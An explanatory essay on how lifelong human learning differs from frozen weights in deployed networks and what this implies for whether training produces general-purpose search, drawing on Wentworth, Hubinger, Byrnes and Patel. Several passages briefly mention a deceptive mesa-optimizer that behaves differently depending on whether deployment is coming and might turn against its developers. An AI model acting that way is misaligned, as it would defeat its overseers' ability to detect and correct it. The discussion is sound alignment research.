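# Lifelong learning in people, frozen weights in deployed networks, and what the difference implies about search

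## How people and deployed networks learn, and the argument from human search

People learn throughout their lives. Experience changes the strength of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and many of those changes last for years. Developers train artificial neural networks like those behind ChatGPT and Claude for weeks or months, but a network's internal connections don't change after release. What a user types can change the network's next answer, but it doesn't alter those connections.

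This difference matters to a debate in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Some alignment researchers expect training to produce networks that search, meaning that they work out a plan for a given goal instead of reproducing whatever worked in training. A network with a general ability to search could pursue goals it was never trained on, which would make it more useful but harder to predict. People can plan for almost any goal, which is evidence that this ability can arise. But people also never stop learning, and it is unclear how much of their planning depends on that.

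### One filing system, learned two ways

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs are good. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, defines learning as this adjustment of weights. When the trained network processes an input, it uses the weights to compute temporary values called activations. Different inputs produce different activations, which are discarded along with the input, but the weights stay the same.

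An office might file contracts by client and year, except those with public bodies, which it files by tender number. A new employee keeps the rule sheet on her desk for the first week. After a month she checks it only for odd cases, and after six months she walks to the right drawer while talking about something else. Each correction from a colleague changes some of her synapses, and over time her brain turns the recent memories into lasting ones, a process neuroscientists call consolidation. She also learns things the sheet leaves out, such as that one client changed its name and has two drawers.

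A network given the same job has no record of this office, so somebody pastes the rule sheet into the prompt, the text that the network receives, along with the contract. The rules shape the network's activations, and it picks the right drawer. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means improving at a task by using information in the current input, through activations alone. The network doesn't keep the rules for the next conversation, so somebody has to paste the sheet in again. If nobody has written down the detail about the two drawers, the network will be as likely to misfile that client's contracts in December as in January.

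The network's weights already hold a knowledge of English, alphabetical order and what a tender is, as well as the ability to use a rule sheet, all from training. Training on many tasks that produces a system able to learn new ones quickly by itself is called meta-learning. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated learning from text in the prompt in 2020. Transformer reports that several companies now offer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one to two million tokens. Two million tokens, or word fragments, come to about 25 novels. The office could put the rule sheet, the staff handbook and a few years of correspondence in the prompt.

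Whether any of this counts as learning is mostly a matter of definition. It doesn't if learning means changing weights, but the filing improves either way. The practical differences are how long the improvement lasts and who has to maintain it.

### What "frozen" means in practice

Frozen weights are weights that nobody changes after a version of a network is released. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises software developers that each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot whose weights it does not update, and that an improved version ships under a new ID. The software around the model can still change, including the safety classifiers and the logic that samples the model's output, and Anthropic warns that this occasionally produces small differences in behaviour. A user who notices slightly different answers from one month to the next is therefore not seeing the model learn.

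Chat products appear to remember people, but they do it with stored text. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, launched in April 2024, saved short notes during a conversation, mostly in response to strong cues such as a request to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's account of its 2026 redesign, describes a background process that goes through past chats and writes up what seems relevant, so that a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore later becomes a note about a past one. The product then supplies this material as context for new conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can view a summary of the material, correct it and delete it. A fact learned in training is spread over billions of weights, so there is no single entry to correct or delete.

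Conversations can affect weights by a second, slower route. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user leaves a certain setting on. Something a user typed can then affect the weights of a later model, along with a great deal of other material.

The weights therefore do change between versions, on the developer's schedule. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on public information up to July 2025, and its knowledge is most reliable up to January of that year. Until a successor is released, the model can get later information only through its context. According to Transformer, a network that trains only on new material tends to lose much of what it had learned (researchers call this catastrophic forgetting). The article somewhat overstates the work this adds when it says an update requires retraining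 on all the old material plus the new, since it also describes methods that need less computation: mixing some old material with the new, or training a small set of extra weights on top of a fixed base.

Companies choose to freeze the weights of deployed networks, but neural networks don't require it. Researchers have built systems that keep changing some weights in use, and The Rio Times reported on a model that edited its own in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). A typical deployed network in 2026 still has fixed weights, with a long context and a file of notes. People, by contrast, do continual learning, in which experience during use makes lasting changes without a separate training phase.

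### Stored answers and answers worked out on the spot

Someone who has driven to the same workplace for a year hardly plans the trip. In the first weeks she compared roads, tried a short cut that turned out to be slow and noted which junction jams at half past eight. What she learned is now a habit that takes almost no effort to use. In an unknown city with a map, she has to work out a route when she needs it. She finds the destination, traces a few possible routes and rejects the one that crosses the river twice.

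The habit is an example of amortization, which means doing a lot of computation once, during learning, and storing a mapping that can answer later cases with little computation. The map-reading is an example of inference-time search, which means working out an answer when it is needed, by generating and comparing possibilities or by solving subproblems. "Inference" is the field's word for using a trained network. Machine learning writers also call the two approaches amortized and direct optimization.

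Let C(s, a) be the loss from plan a in situation s. A direct optimizer searches for the a that minimizes C(s, a), and it starts afresh for every new s. An amortized optimizer uses a function f(s; w), with weights w, to map a situation to a plan. Training chooses w once so that the plans are good on average over the training situations. In use, the system only evaluates f.

Amortization saves time only if the task is repeated often enough. If learning takes time T, using what was learned takes c each time, and searching takes S each time, learning takes less time overall once the number of uses exceeds T / (S − c). Suppose the driver loses 100 minutes to experiments before the commute becomes habit, and would otherwise spend ten minutes a day with the map. Ignoring the small amount of time it takes to use the habit, she breaks even on the tenth day. She would lose time by memorizing the streets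 of a city she will visit only once.

The two methods also fail differently. A stored mapping fails in situations it doesn't generalize to. If the bridge on the commute is closed, a driver following habit still heads for it. Search can find another route if the map shows the closure, but the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of possibilities, and it requires a way to predict where each choice leads. In chess, for example, a program that only searches needs the rules and a huge amount of computing, while a program that relies only on stored responses needs a huge number of games to learn from.

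Developers of language models have the same choice. They can have a model write twenty answers and keep the one that a separate scoring program rates highest, which is search at the time of use. Or they can train the model until its first answer tends to score well, which moves the computation into training.

Cognitive scientists have long studied this split in people. They call the two kinds of behavior model-free (roughly, habit) and model-based (planning with a picture of how the world works), and they find that people use both. People rely on habit when a task is familiar or when something else occupies their attention. They plan when a problem is new and hard and they have some energy for it.

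Whether a system's weights change in use is a separate question from whether it searches in use. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare make the same distinction. They group in-context learning with continual learning, and put search in another group, which includes chain-of-thought (having a model write out its reasoning before it answers) and picking the best of many samples. Frozen weights do not rule out search, since a car's navigation program searches every time somebody enters an address and need never learn anything. The open questions are whether training a network tends to put search inside it, and how far the human case supports that conclusion.

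### Wentworth's argument that training favours search

The argument from human search comes from *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Its first example is Benito, who helps run the forum. Over a couple of years, Benito had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set moderation policies, build a prototype of an office and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. He did most of these tasks only once and did them decently, which practice at the particular task cannot explain.

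Wentworth considers only how a person finds a plan, not how they gather information or carry the plan out. He defines a general-purpose search process as one that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It need not solve every possible problem. Such a process is retargetable, meaning that it can work on a new goal when only the goal specification changes, as a route-finder can plan a new trip when somebody enters a different start and end.

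The definition doesn't specify how a search works internally. Many of the people Wentworth argued with pictured search as generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones, and doubted that training would favour such a wasteful method. He agrees that it is wasteful but denies that people search that way. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store starts with a tight constraint, her full calendar, and leaves the choice of store for later because there are plenty of stores. Then she remembers she is buying frozen food and moves the trip to the end of the day. She has ruled out most possible plans without considering a complete one. Standard route-finding programs similarly find a way from Los Angeles to Seattle by solving the routes to places in between.

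Efficient search needs heuristics, rules of thumb about where to look, but heuristics tend to be specialized. Straight-line distance, for example, helps on a road trip but is useless for moderating an online debate. He argues that there are general methods for producing heuristics. One is to drop most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier version, and use that solution as a guide to the original. If a searcher ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, and its length can be used to decide which corridors to try first. He adds that heuristics usually depend much more on the environment than on the goal. When a person is short of time, it helps to check the calendar first, whether she is planning a holiday or a meeting.

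Wentworth distinguishes heuristics from cached solutions, which are answers kept from earlier problems. A heuristic steers the search, whereas a cached solution mostly speeds it up by removing a subproblem. In the comments, Lucius Bushnaq objected that both come from the same trick of replacing a hard problem with a related one that is easier, either because it has fewer constraints or because its answer is already known. The distinction is still useful for comparing people and networks. A lifetime of learning supplies both heuristics and cached solutions, and a large enough stock of cached solutions could leave very little to search for.

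He gives three reasons why training should favour general-purpose search. The first is compactness. If a solution needs fewer of a network's weights, the remaining weights can take many values without spoiling it, so more settings of the network contain the solution and training is more likely to find one. He takes this idea from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which applied it to mesa-optimizers, trained models that themselves run an optimization process such as search when in use. The second is variety, because a system that meets many kinds of problem in training has to be general to do well. Together, compactness and variety favour a few general parts over many special ones. For example, a table of routes between every ordered pair of 1,000 towns has 999,000 entries, while a route-finder needs a map and one procedure. The third is recursion. Search breaks a problem into subproblems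 that are also search problems, and only a process that accepts any goal, rather than a fixed one, can call itself to solve them.

Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, gave a reason that Wentworth agreed he had missed. Situations keep arising that nobody could have memorized a response to, and when failure is fatal, this puts direct pressure on a system to work out a response.

The sharpest objection to the compactness step came from Ivan Vendrov, who replied that the usual training methods favour small weights, not short descriptions of the solution. If most weights were free to vary, he argued, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of ten or more, but they had managed only about two before performance collapsed. Bushnaq thought that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent, and that a factor of two was already a lot of freedom. Much smaller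 models have since matched GPT-3 after longer training on more text. That weakens Vendrov's figure, though training a smaller model is not quite the same test as shrinking an existing one. It remains unsettled whether favouring small weights amounts to favouring short descriptions.

Vendrov also objected that recursion favours search only in networks with loops, and transformers, the design behind current language models, have none. Each pass through a transformer runs a fixed number of layers. But a language model's output becomes part of its next input, so a model that writes out its reasoning has a kind of loop through the text. Leading models now do this at length, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2022. Vendrov himself said that the post had moved him substantially towards expecting search to emerge.

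The definition is a weaker part of the argument. Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, complained that it is broad enough to include a fixed formula that solves a whole class of problems in one step, without comparing anything. Even a stored mapping from goals to plans, if it were wide enough, would meet the definition with no inference-time search. Only the claim that such a mapping would be impossibly large rules this out. Whether a mapping is too large depends on how much a system can store and how often it can add to that store, and people and deployed networks differ here.

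The argument uses people as proof that general-purpose search exists in a system shaped by selection, and also as the model for how that search works. The second use is weaker, because the grocery trip is only a sketch of everyday thinking (most of it subconscious, by Wentworth's own account) and no experiment supports it. The first is solid within its limits, but Benito came to his tasks after decades of synaptic change, which continued while he worked. Even a two-day search for housing includes a night's sleep, during which synapses also change. Wentworth does not ask how much of Benito's skill comes from a fixed planning ability and how much from learning along the way, although alignment researchers had debated a closely related question in 2020, about information that reaches a system only at run time.

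The argument from human search leaves out lifelong learning, which could strengthen or weaken it. Lifelong learning may give people so many ready answers that they need less search than a frozen network would, in which case the fact that they still search is strong evidence that the network needs to search too. Alternatively, people may solve new problems partly by changing their synapses, so that their planning depends on learning, and a frozen network would lack that part of the mechanism.

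## Whether a system that keeps learning needs less search

If lifelong learning supplies ready answers, a system that keeps learning should need less search than one with frozen weights. Alignment researchers Wentworth and Evan Hubinger disagreed about a version of this idea in 2020, in the comments on Wentworth's *Alignment By Default*. They argued about whether a system that never stops training would still develop a search process of its own.

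### What counts as a mesa-optimizer

Their dispute used the term "mesa-optimizer", which Hubinger had helped to introduce. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is also an optimizer by this definition, because it searches through settings of the weights. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that another optimizer produced.

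The definition concerns the algorithm inside a system, so behaviour alone doesn't settle whether a system meets it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without running any search, because the person who designed it did the searching.

People are the paper's main example from nature. Evolution corresponds to training, and human brains are the mesa-optimizers it produced. Plants mostly carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. One forum commenter objected that people don't fit the definition, since presumably no part of the brain encodes an explicit objective that the rest maximizes. That is a fair complaint about the wording, but somebody tracing routes on a map is still comparing possibilities, which is the part of the definition that matters here.

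Some tasks don't need a mesa-optimizer. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training a network on the game creates no pressure to learn search.

### Wentworth and Hubinger on run-time information

Wentworth started from the idea that mesa-optimizers appear because a system has information when it acts that it lacked in training, and that information has to be processed on the spot. The mesa-optimizer does this using weights that training chose earlier. He then imagined a system with no separate training phase, which optimizes all of its weights at run time. The new optimum would overwrite any weights left from earlier training, so he saw no place for a mesa-optimizer. He thought this would take far too much computation in practice, but he meant it as a way to sort alignment problems by whether they would still arise in such a system.

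Suppose the council closes a bridge at eight in the morning. A delivery network that finished training last month has to use the closure notice to work out a detour. A system that could retrain completely after receiving the notice but before the drive might already have the detour in its weights, and would only have to follow it.

Hubinger replied with an example from reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. At each timestep t, a network with weights θₜ takes an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ. A policy gradient method then updates the weights:

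θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + rₜ ∇θ log P(aₜ | πθₜ)

Here πθₜ is the policy, the way the current weights turn situations into actions. The gradient term, ∇θ log P, is the direction to move the weights to make the chosen action more probable. Multiplying it by the reward makes a well-rewarded action more likely next time, while a reward of zero leaves the weights unchanged.

Hubinger pointed out that this is how standard reinforcement learning trains a network, except that training never stops for deployment. If the standard method produces a mesa-optimizer, the endless version must produce one too, because each update is the same whether or not the weights will later be frozen. A network in an environment varied enough to require search still has to learn to search. He allowed one exception, for a deceptive network that knows whether a deployment stage is coming and behaves accordingly.

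Hubinger gave a shorter version of the argument on LessWrong, where a reader had asked whether mesa-optimization was still much of a threat if a model kept learning throughout deployment, and whether the usual practice of training first and deploying afterwards would last. He answered that an online learner (one that updates as it goes) at step t is equivalent to a system trained on steps 1 to t − 1 and then deployed on step t. The equivalence applies just as well to search, though Hubinger's concern was safety. He argued that continued learning wouldn't make training any less likely to instil the wrong goal, and that an update after an unrecoverable mistake comes too late. He granted that continued learning might make it harder for a deceptive model to turn against its developers.

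In a discussion under his own post, Wentworth said he meant optimizing the weights to convergence, the point where no further change improves them, before every action, rather than taking a single gradient step between actions. He agreed that Hubinger's online learner should develop a mesa-optimizer if relevant new data came in at every step. In that setup, each moment of action counts as run time and everything before it counts as training.

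Hubinger doubted that convergence meant anything for a single timestep, since it is a property of a limit. He suggested that Wentworth might mean the optimal policy:

π* = argmax over π of E[Σ rₜ | π]

π* is the policy with the highest expected total reward. Wentworth accepted this definition, provided that the sum covered only the timesteps taken so far, and concluded that full re-optimization removes the problem if π* contains no mesa-optimizer. If π* does contain one, the reward favours having it, so the fault lies in the objective the developers chose.

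The dilemma settles which kind of alignment problem a mesa-optimizer would be, but it doesn't establish that search goes away. Wentworth thought that full re-optimization would probably find the same mesa-optimizer as before. A good reason to expect this is that a sum over past timesteps contains no reward for the action the system is about to take. Even a policy that fits the past perfectly receives this morning's closure notice as a new input and has to turn it into a route.

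To put the detour into the weights, the re-optimization would also need to predict how each possible route would turn out today. But adjusting the weights until they produce the route with the best prediction is itself a search for today's plan. The training procedure does this search instead of the network, and uses much more computation per action. Wentworth's limiting case is therefore little evidence that learning reduces search overall. It is also far from what people do, since they don't optimize all their synapses before each action.

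### Responding to new information without searching

Hubinger's argument about the updates is well supported, but Hubinger assumes an environment that requires search. Wentworth assumed that new information at run time calls for a mesa-optimizer. Both assumptions may be wrong, because a system can respond to new information without searching. A thermostat, for example, responds to a temperature that nobody knew in advance by comparing it with a setting.

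Some trained systems that appear to learn during a task could be doing something almost as simple. One forum commenter gave the example of a network that picks images and receives rewards. Nine times out of ten, it could pick the image that had earned the most reward in the last ten timesteps, and otherwise pick at random. This rule adapts to rewards that arrive only at run time, but it involves no planning. Another commenter described a small network that learned to collect keys in a simple game. It went to the nearest key, wherever it was, without explicit search.

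In both cases, training can store a mapping from new information to a response. Search becomes attractive when the mapping would have to cover too many combinations. In a town with 40 roads, a driver could learn 40 detours, one for each road that might close. If any three roads might close at once, there are 9,880 combinations, most of which she will never encounter. A route-finding program doesn't need to store more detours for three closures than for one.

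Even this comparison slightly underrates stored mappings, because a good one generalizes. The driver may learn that the ring road is the best way round almost any closure in the centre, and that one rule covers thousands of combinations.

### How much is new between updates

Hubinger and colleagues gave a simple mathematical model of when training should produce search. Suppose an environment has N different situations, each needing a completely different policy. Training has a total of P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Producing a network that can do x bits of search at run time uses up f(x) of that total. Training divides what is left among the N situations, so the optimization applied to each one is

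(P − f(x)) / N + x

Only the first term shrinks as N grows, because training has to prepare for every situation, while a search deals only with the situation at hand. If f is smooth and rises more and more steeply, the best x is where f′(x) = N, the point at which one more bit of search ability would take N more bits of training.

As an invented example, let P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x². With 20 situations, the best choice is 1 bit of search, which raises the total per situation from 50 bits to 50.5. With 100 situations, the best choice is 5 bits, which raises the total from 10 to 12.5. With 200 situations, the best choice is 10 bits, which uses the whole training budget and raises the total from 5 to 10.

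The paper calls this a toy model that makes questionable assumptions. One of them, that every situation needs a completely distinct policy, especially favors search, because real situations overlap and the same tuning can work for many of them.

The paper uses the model to compare varied environments with uniform ones, but the model also helps with continued learning. N can stand for the number of situations a system must be ready for before its next update. A frozen network's weights must handle everything users bring it over months. A person who learns every day, and has some idea of what will come up tomorrow, can prepare for far fewer situations.

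Wentworth's full re-optimization corresponds roughly to N = 1, if it can take the current situation into account. With the numbers above, the best amount of search inside the network is 0.05 bits, or practically none. Hubinger's online learner makes one small update at a time and can't retune itself for tomorrow's situations, so its N stays about as large as it was in training. On this reading, Wentworth and Hubinger reached different answers largely because they imagined updates of very different sizes. People fall between the two. A person can learn a new route to work in a day, but a day's learning has far less to draw on than months of training.

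The line between training and deployment isn't always sharp in machines either. A commenter on a related post pointed out that developers kept training KataGo, a leading Go program, while people were using it. The line is sharper for today's large language models, and a lot that is new can accumulate between releases.

### When storing an answer pays

Whether a system that keeps learning needs less search depends on both the number of new situations and how often the same situation comes back before the system loses what it learned. The following calculation illustrates this with invented figures.

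Suppose search takes S = 100 units of computation per case, using a stored answer takes c = 1, and learning the answer takes L = 2,000, once. The break-even formula from the commute, here L / (S − c), gives about 20.2 cases. After 20 cases, search has taken slightly less computation in total, 2,000 units against 2,020. From the 21st case on, learning and storing the answer takes less.

A person who meets the case five times a week meets it for the 21st time at the start of the fifth week. Over 50 weeks she meets it 250 times, and learning reduces her total from 25,000 to 2,250.

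A network that meets the same case just as often, but loses what it has learned after every five cases, does better to search each time. Learning the answer and using it five times would take 2,005 units of computation, while searching five times takes 500. Over the same 50 weeks, searching takes 25,000 units. Learning would take less computation only if the network kept the answer for at least 21 cases.

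The comparison changes if the developer's training already covered the problem. The network then uses 1 unit for each case, starting with the first. The developer has already used the 2,000 units for learning, and sharing them among 1,000 users like this one adds 2 units to each user's total.

| System | Method | Cost of 250 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Person who keeps what she learns | Learns once, then uses the stored answer | 2,250 |
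| Network that starts afresh every five cases | Searches every time | 25,000 |
| Network whose training covered the problem | Uses the stored answer from the start | 250, plus 2 for its share of training |

Frozen weights therefore don't always mean more search. A tenancy dispute may come up once in a person's life and many thousands of times in a network's training text, so the person has to work out what the network may already have learned. The opposite happens in an office that keeps one client's files in two drawers. An employee soon learns this and stops thinking about it, while the network has nothing stored about it and has to work it out.

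The calculation leaves out notes, which can carry an answer from one conversation to the next, though the system has to read them again. It also assumes that cases repeat exactly. Suppose instead that one case in ten is new and never comes back, and that the person has stored answers for the other nine. A hundred cases then take 90 units of computation for the stored answers and 1,000 for the searches. Learning has cut her searches to a tenth of her cases, but she still needs search for the new ones, and it takes up about 92% of her computation.

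Learning can also make search easier. Someone who gets to know a city picks up rules of thumb about where the traffic is, and these help her plan trips she has never made. If they reduce the effort of a search from 100 units to 40, storing a complete answer saves effort overall only from the 52nd case instead of the 21st. A system that keeps learning may therefore go on searching for longer before it switches to stored answers. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues thought that letting a network save intermediate results and return to them would make mesa-optimizers more likely, because it gives the network more time to compute.

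"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) also argues that training pressures affect how much a model searches. A penalty on run time should favour stored heuristics over search. A penalty on the length of the learned program should do the reverse, because a search procedure can be shorter than the heuristics it replaces, an argument Wentworth later adopted. The paper notes that developers spent vastly more computation on training a model than on running it, which favoured stored heuristics. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer have since moved some of that computation back to run time.

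### From people to frozen networks

If Hubinger is right, people's lifelong learning does little to weaken them as evidence about networks. A varied environment rewards a learner for searching whether or not the learning later stops, so a network trained on sufficiently varied tasks should face the same kind of pressure to search as people.

However, his equivalence covers only one step at a time. A network frozen after step T handles step T + 1,000 with the weights it had at step T, while an online learner has made 999 more updates by then. The two were under the same pressure up to the freeze, but they now have different stored answers. How often each needs to search depends on how much of the later work repeats.

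Wentworth's reasoning suggests that people are stronger evidence that frozen networks have a use for search. A frozen network receives its information about a particular user or office after its last update, so it has to process that information at run time. People learn constantly and still have to search for new plans. On problems that training didn't cover, a frozen network should have at least as much use for search as people do.

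A network that would benefit from search in deployment may still be unable to do it, though, because training selects for what helps during training. The calculated figure of 25,000 for the network that starts afresh depends on the assumption that it can search. A network without that ability would get many of the cases wrong, and its weights wouldn't change in response. A network learns to search only if training contains enough problems that stored responses can't handle. So Hubinger's focus on training is a better guide to whether a network will search, while Wentworth's focus on what arrives afterwards is more useful for judging how much it would gain from searching.

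Neither argument separates search from learning in the human case. Hubinger and colleagues compare training with evolution, which doesn't rewrite a person's genes during her life. In their comparison, frozen weights correspond more closely to the genome than to the synapses, and synaptic learning, like planning, is something the finished system does at run time. People therefore show that selection can produce a system that both searches and keeps learning, but not that it would produce the same search in a system that couldn't make lasting changes to itself.

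## The view that lifetime learning cannot be replaced by context

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, compares people and networks differently from Hubinger. He likens the genome to human-written source code and a person's lifetime to a training run. Weights correspond to synapses, and a deployed network resembles a brain whose synapses have stopped changing. He treats learning and planning in people as parts of one algorithm, and argues that no amount of context can replace the learning.

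### Planning that is built in

In 2020 Byrnes described two ways to get a system that plans. Training can produce a mesa-optimizer, or programmers can write the planner themselves and steer it while it runs. Byrnes calls the second kind of system a steered optimizer.

The inner layer of a steered optimizer is a single algorithm that learns, models the world, plans and acts, and is never reset. An outer layer monitors it and sends it rewards. Programmers can't write the goal directly into the inner layer, because it starts with no concepts. If they want it to make paperclips, it has to run long enough to form a concept of a paperclip before rewards can attach a goal to that concept.

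Byrnes thinks the brain works more or less like this, with the neocortex as the inner layer and older, deeper structures as the outer one. Suppose someone tries a new food and loves it. A signal from the deeper structures gives her neocortex a new goal, to eat that food again, and she works out that a shop across town sells it. She had to learn the taste and the location of the shop, but in Byrnes's picture the procedure for turning a goal into a plan was part of the algorithm she was born with.

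This weakens Wentworth's use of people as evidence. If genes supply the planner, human learning never had to produce search. A language model's source code specifies only layers and a rule for adjusting their weights, so any search inside the model has to come from training. People would then be evidence of how well a system plans when its design includes planning, but only weak evidence of whether training would add planning to a design that lacks it.

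Byrnes acknowledges that evolution complicates this. Evolution's search also produced the inborn planner, so the brain fits both of his descriptions. He doubts that AI developers will copy evolution, because people are good at designing learning algorithms and automated searches for them are very slow. One search that its makers considered large added only 385 bits to a network's design, while trained weights can hold billions of bits.

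However, that argument concerns who designs the learning algorithm. Byrnes expects the learned part of a brain-like system to be narrow, mostly a model of the world, without a second planner. A language model's weights are not restricted in this way, because they have to supply everything the model can do. His view therefore weakens the evidence that people provide for search in networks, but it is not evidence against such search. His view of the brain is also a hypothesis, and even if it is right, the inborn planner might be crude, and adults might have learned most of their skill at planning.

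### One problem, solved twice

Byrnes also argues from an example in economics. Suppose an AI has learned that demand curves usually slope down, which implies that employers hire fewer people when wages rise. It then reads that many studies find that minimum wages don't increase unemployment. It needs to form a more refined view that fits both, and then build on that view.

A system that learns continually handles a contradiction in the same way whenever it appears. A contradiction in a language model's training data changes the model's weights, but the same contradiction in a user's document after release changes only its activations. Developers therefore need two mechanisms for one job. Byrnes considers this job close to the central problem of general intelligence, and he counts needing only one mechanism for it as an advantage of continual learning.

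The second mechanism may take less work to build than this suggests, because developers don't have to design it. GPT-3's in-context learning came out of ordinary training on text. But a by-product of training won't necessarily work as well as training itself.

One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that people also have two mechanisms, short-term and long-term memory, and doubted that this was a coincidence. Byrnes agrees that the pattern of neurons active at a given moment is a fair counterpart to in-context learning. But he thinks it covers very little, and that even remembering a new acquaintance's name a minute later depends on synapses. Another reader replied that people on a sedative that blocks lasting memories can still do this. Byrnes was mildly surprised but kept his view, adding that he was unsure of the biochemistry. The brain is therefore a doubtful example of a system with only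 one learning mechanism. But except in severe amnesia, people never reach a point after which only the short-term mechanism works.

### Copying a learner

In 2026 Byrnes argued that a frozen network can't learn to imitate a system that keeps learning. He defines "real" continual learning as an algorithm that chooses actions and a rule that permanently changes the algorithm's weights so that later actions are better. Such a system can start from random weights, reach expert level, and discover things that nobody has shown it. His examples include the human brain and the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games.

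A Q-network estimates Q(s, a; w), the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s, given its weights w. In its simplest form, it learns by this rule after each move:

w ← w + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′; w) − Q(s, a; w)] ∇w Q(s, a; w)

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The number γ discounts later rewards, and α sets the size of the step. The bracketed term is the error in the old estimate. If the old estimate was 5 points, the reward is 1 and the highest estimate for the new situation is 6, the error is 2 (with γ set to 1), and the update raises the old estimate. Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

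Byrnes imagines training a transformer to predict a Q-network's moves as it spends a million steps learning the video game Breakout. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by outputting the move it assigns the highest probability. The Q-network would have kept improving over the next ten million moves and found strategies it had never used before. Byrnes says the transformer would not do this, even with a context window long enough to hold all ten million moves.

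His reason concerns the hypothesis space, the set of possible explanations available to a learning method. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power, described in theory as Solomonoff induction, could consider every program. With enough data it would settle on the Q-network itself, including its update rule, and would keep improving. Training a transformer can only produce something the transformer can compute in a forward pass, one trip through its layers, so it settles on whatever comes closest to the Q-network. To keep up, the transformer would have to run a second neural network inside its activations and update it millions of times.

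A commenter made the argument more precise. Each update depends on the one before, so a transformer with D layers can make at most roughly D updates in a forward pass, however long its context. A network with 100 layers could therefore make at most about 100 updates, which is 10,000 times fewer than a million. The commenter concluded that the limit comes from the transformer design and would apply under any training method. Byrnes holds the broader view that no form of training can teach a frozen transformer to learn in this way.

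Byrnes says that written reasoning does not get around the limit. A model that writes 10,000 tokens makes 10,000 forward passes, which with 100 layers allows up to a million sequential steps, so the number of steps is no longer the obvious obstacle. But very little information goes from the end of one pass to the start of the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries less than 17 bits, while a single Q-network update can alter every weight. Later passes can also look back at earlier activations, but each layer can use only what the layers below it computed.

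This argument is strong against copying a long learning process step by step, but weaker against a cruder method that reaches a similar result in fewer steps. Researchers have tried to train transformers to use such methods, in work known as algorithm distillation. Byrnes believes the resulting networks copy their teacher's strategies but not its learning.

### Textbooks in the context window

Byrnes proposes an experiment on language models that he says nobody has done. Developers would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training data and train a model on the rest. They would then put several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

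The concepts in linear algebra depend on one another. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. A student with the same books works through them for weeks, and her synapses change as she does. By the fourth week she can understand her own notes and pages that made no sense to her in the first. The model starts every forward pass with the same weights, so each time it has only its fixed number of layers to get from knowing nothing about matrices to understanding eigenvectors. Any notes it has written are more text that it has to understand within those layers. Byrnes adds that the student's notes wouldn't help her much either if she could send them back to herself in the first week.

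Byrnes extends the idea to what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Human geniuses sealed off from the world for 100 years, with a virtual world to live in, would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Byrnes thinks that language models with long contexts and fixed weights would not, because they could never become fluent in concepts missing from their training. He expects a much smaller difference over one minute, since people can't learn much in that time either.

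The evidence he offers is indirect. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, researchers on the frontier of a subject report that models fall back on familiar ideas, and models do worse on unusual private software than on common tasks. All three fit his theory, but they also fit a weaker one in which models can learn new concepts from context, but only slowly and unreliably. New models can overturn his reading of how models do at the frontier more quickly than the rest of his case.

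One reader worried that, ten years ago, the same argument would have ruled out today's models, which now do programming tasks that take a person eight hours, including navigating unfamiliar code. Byrnes answered that this isn't learning. The Pile, a collection of training text, contains about two billion lines of code, which would take a person about 100 years to read without sleeping. Someone who had read all that could do the eight-hour tasks by combining things she already knew.

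If so, these models rely on a huge amount of stored knowledge. But to meet a new goal with known pieces, they still have to choose among combinations, which may require search. Byrnes argues that a frozen network is limited in the concepts it can plan with, but his argument doesn't settle how well it can plan with the ones it has. Benito's two-day hunt for housing involved no concepts that a language model lacks. A mathematician who spends five years on a problem may have to invent several new concepts, each building on the last.

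Byrnes doesn't conclude that language models are unintelligent or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He accepts research showing that in-context learning can imitate a few weight updates, and he allows that a network with a billion-number memory passed from step to step could in principle imitate another network's learning. But he doesn't believe that training would find such a network or that it would be practical to run. He also expects someone to eventually invent real continual learning, as code that changes weights.

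### Patel on learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, came to a similar view by using language models for office work. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he described spending over a hundred hours building small tools with the models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and draft essays. (Patel takes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that could automate nearly all office jobs.) He rated the results five out of ten. His main complaint was that the models didn't get better, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked.

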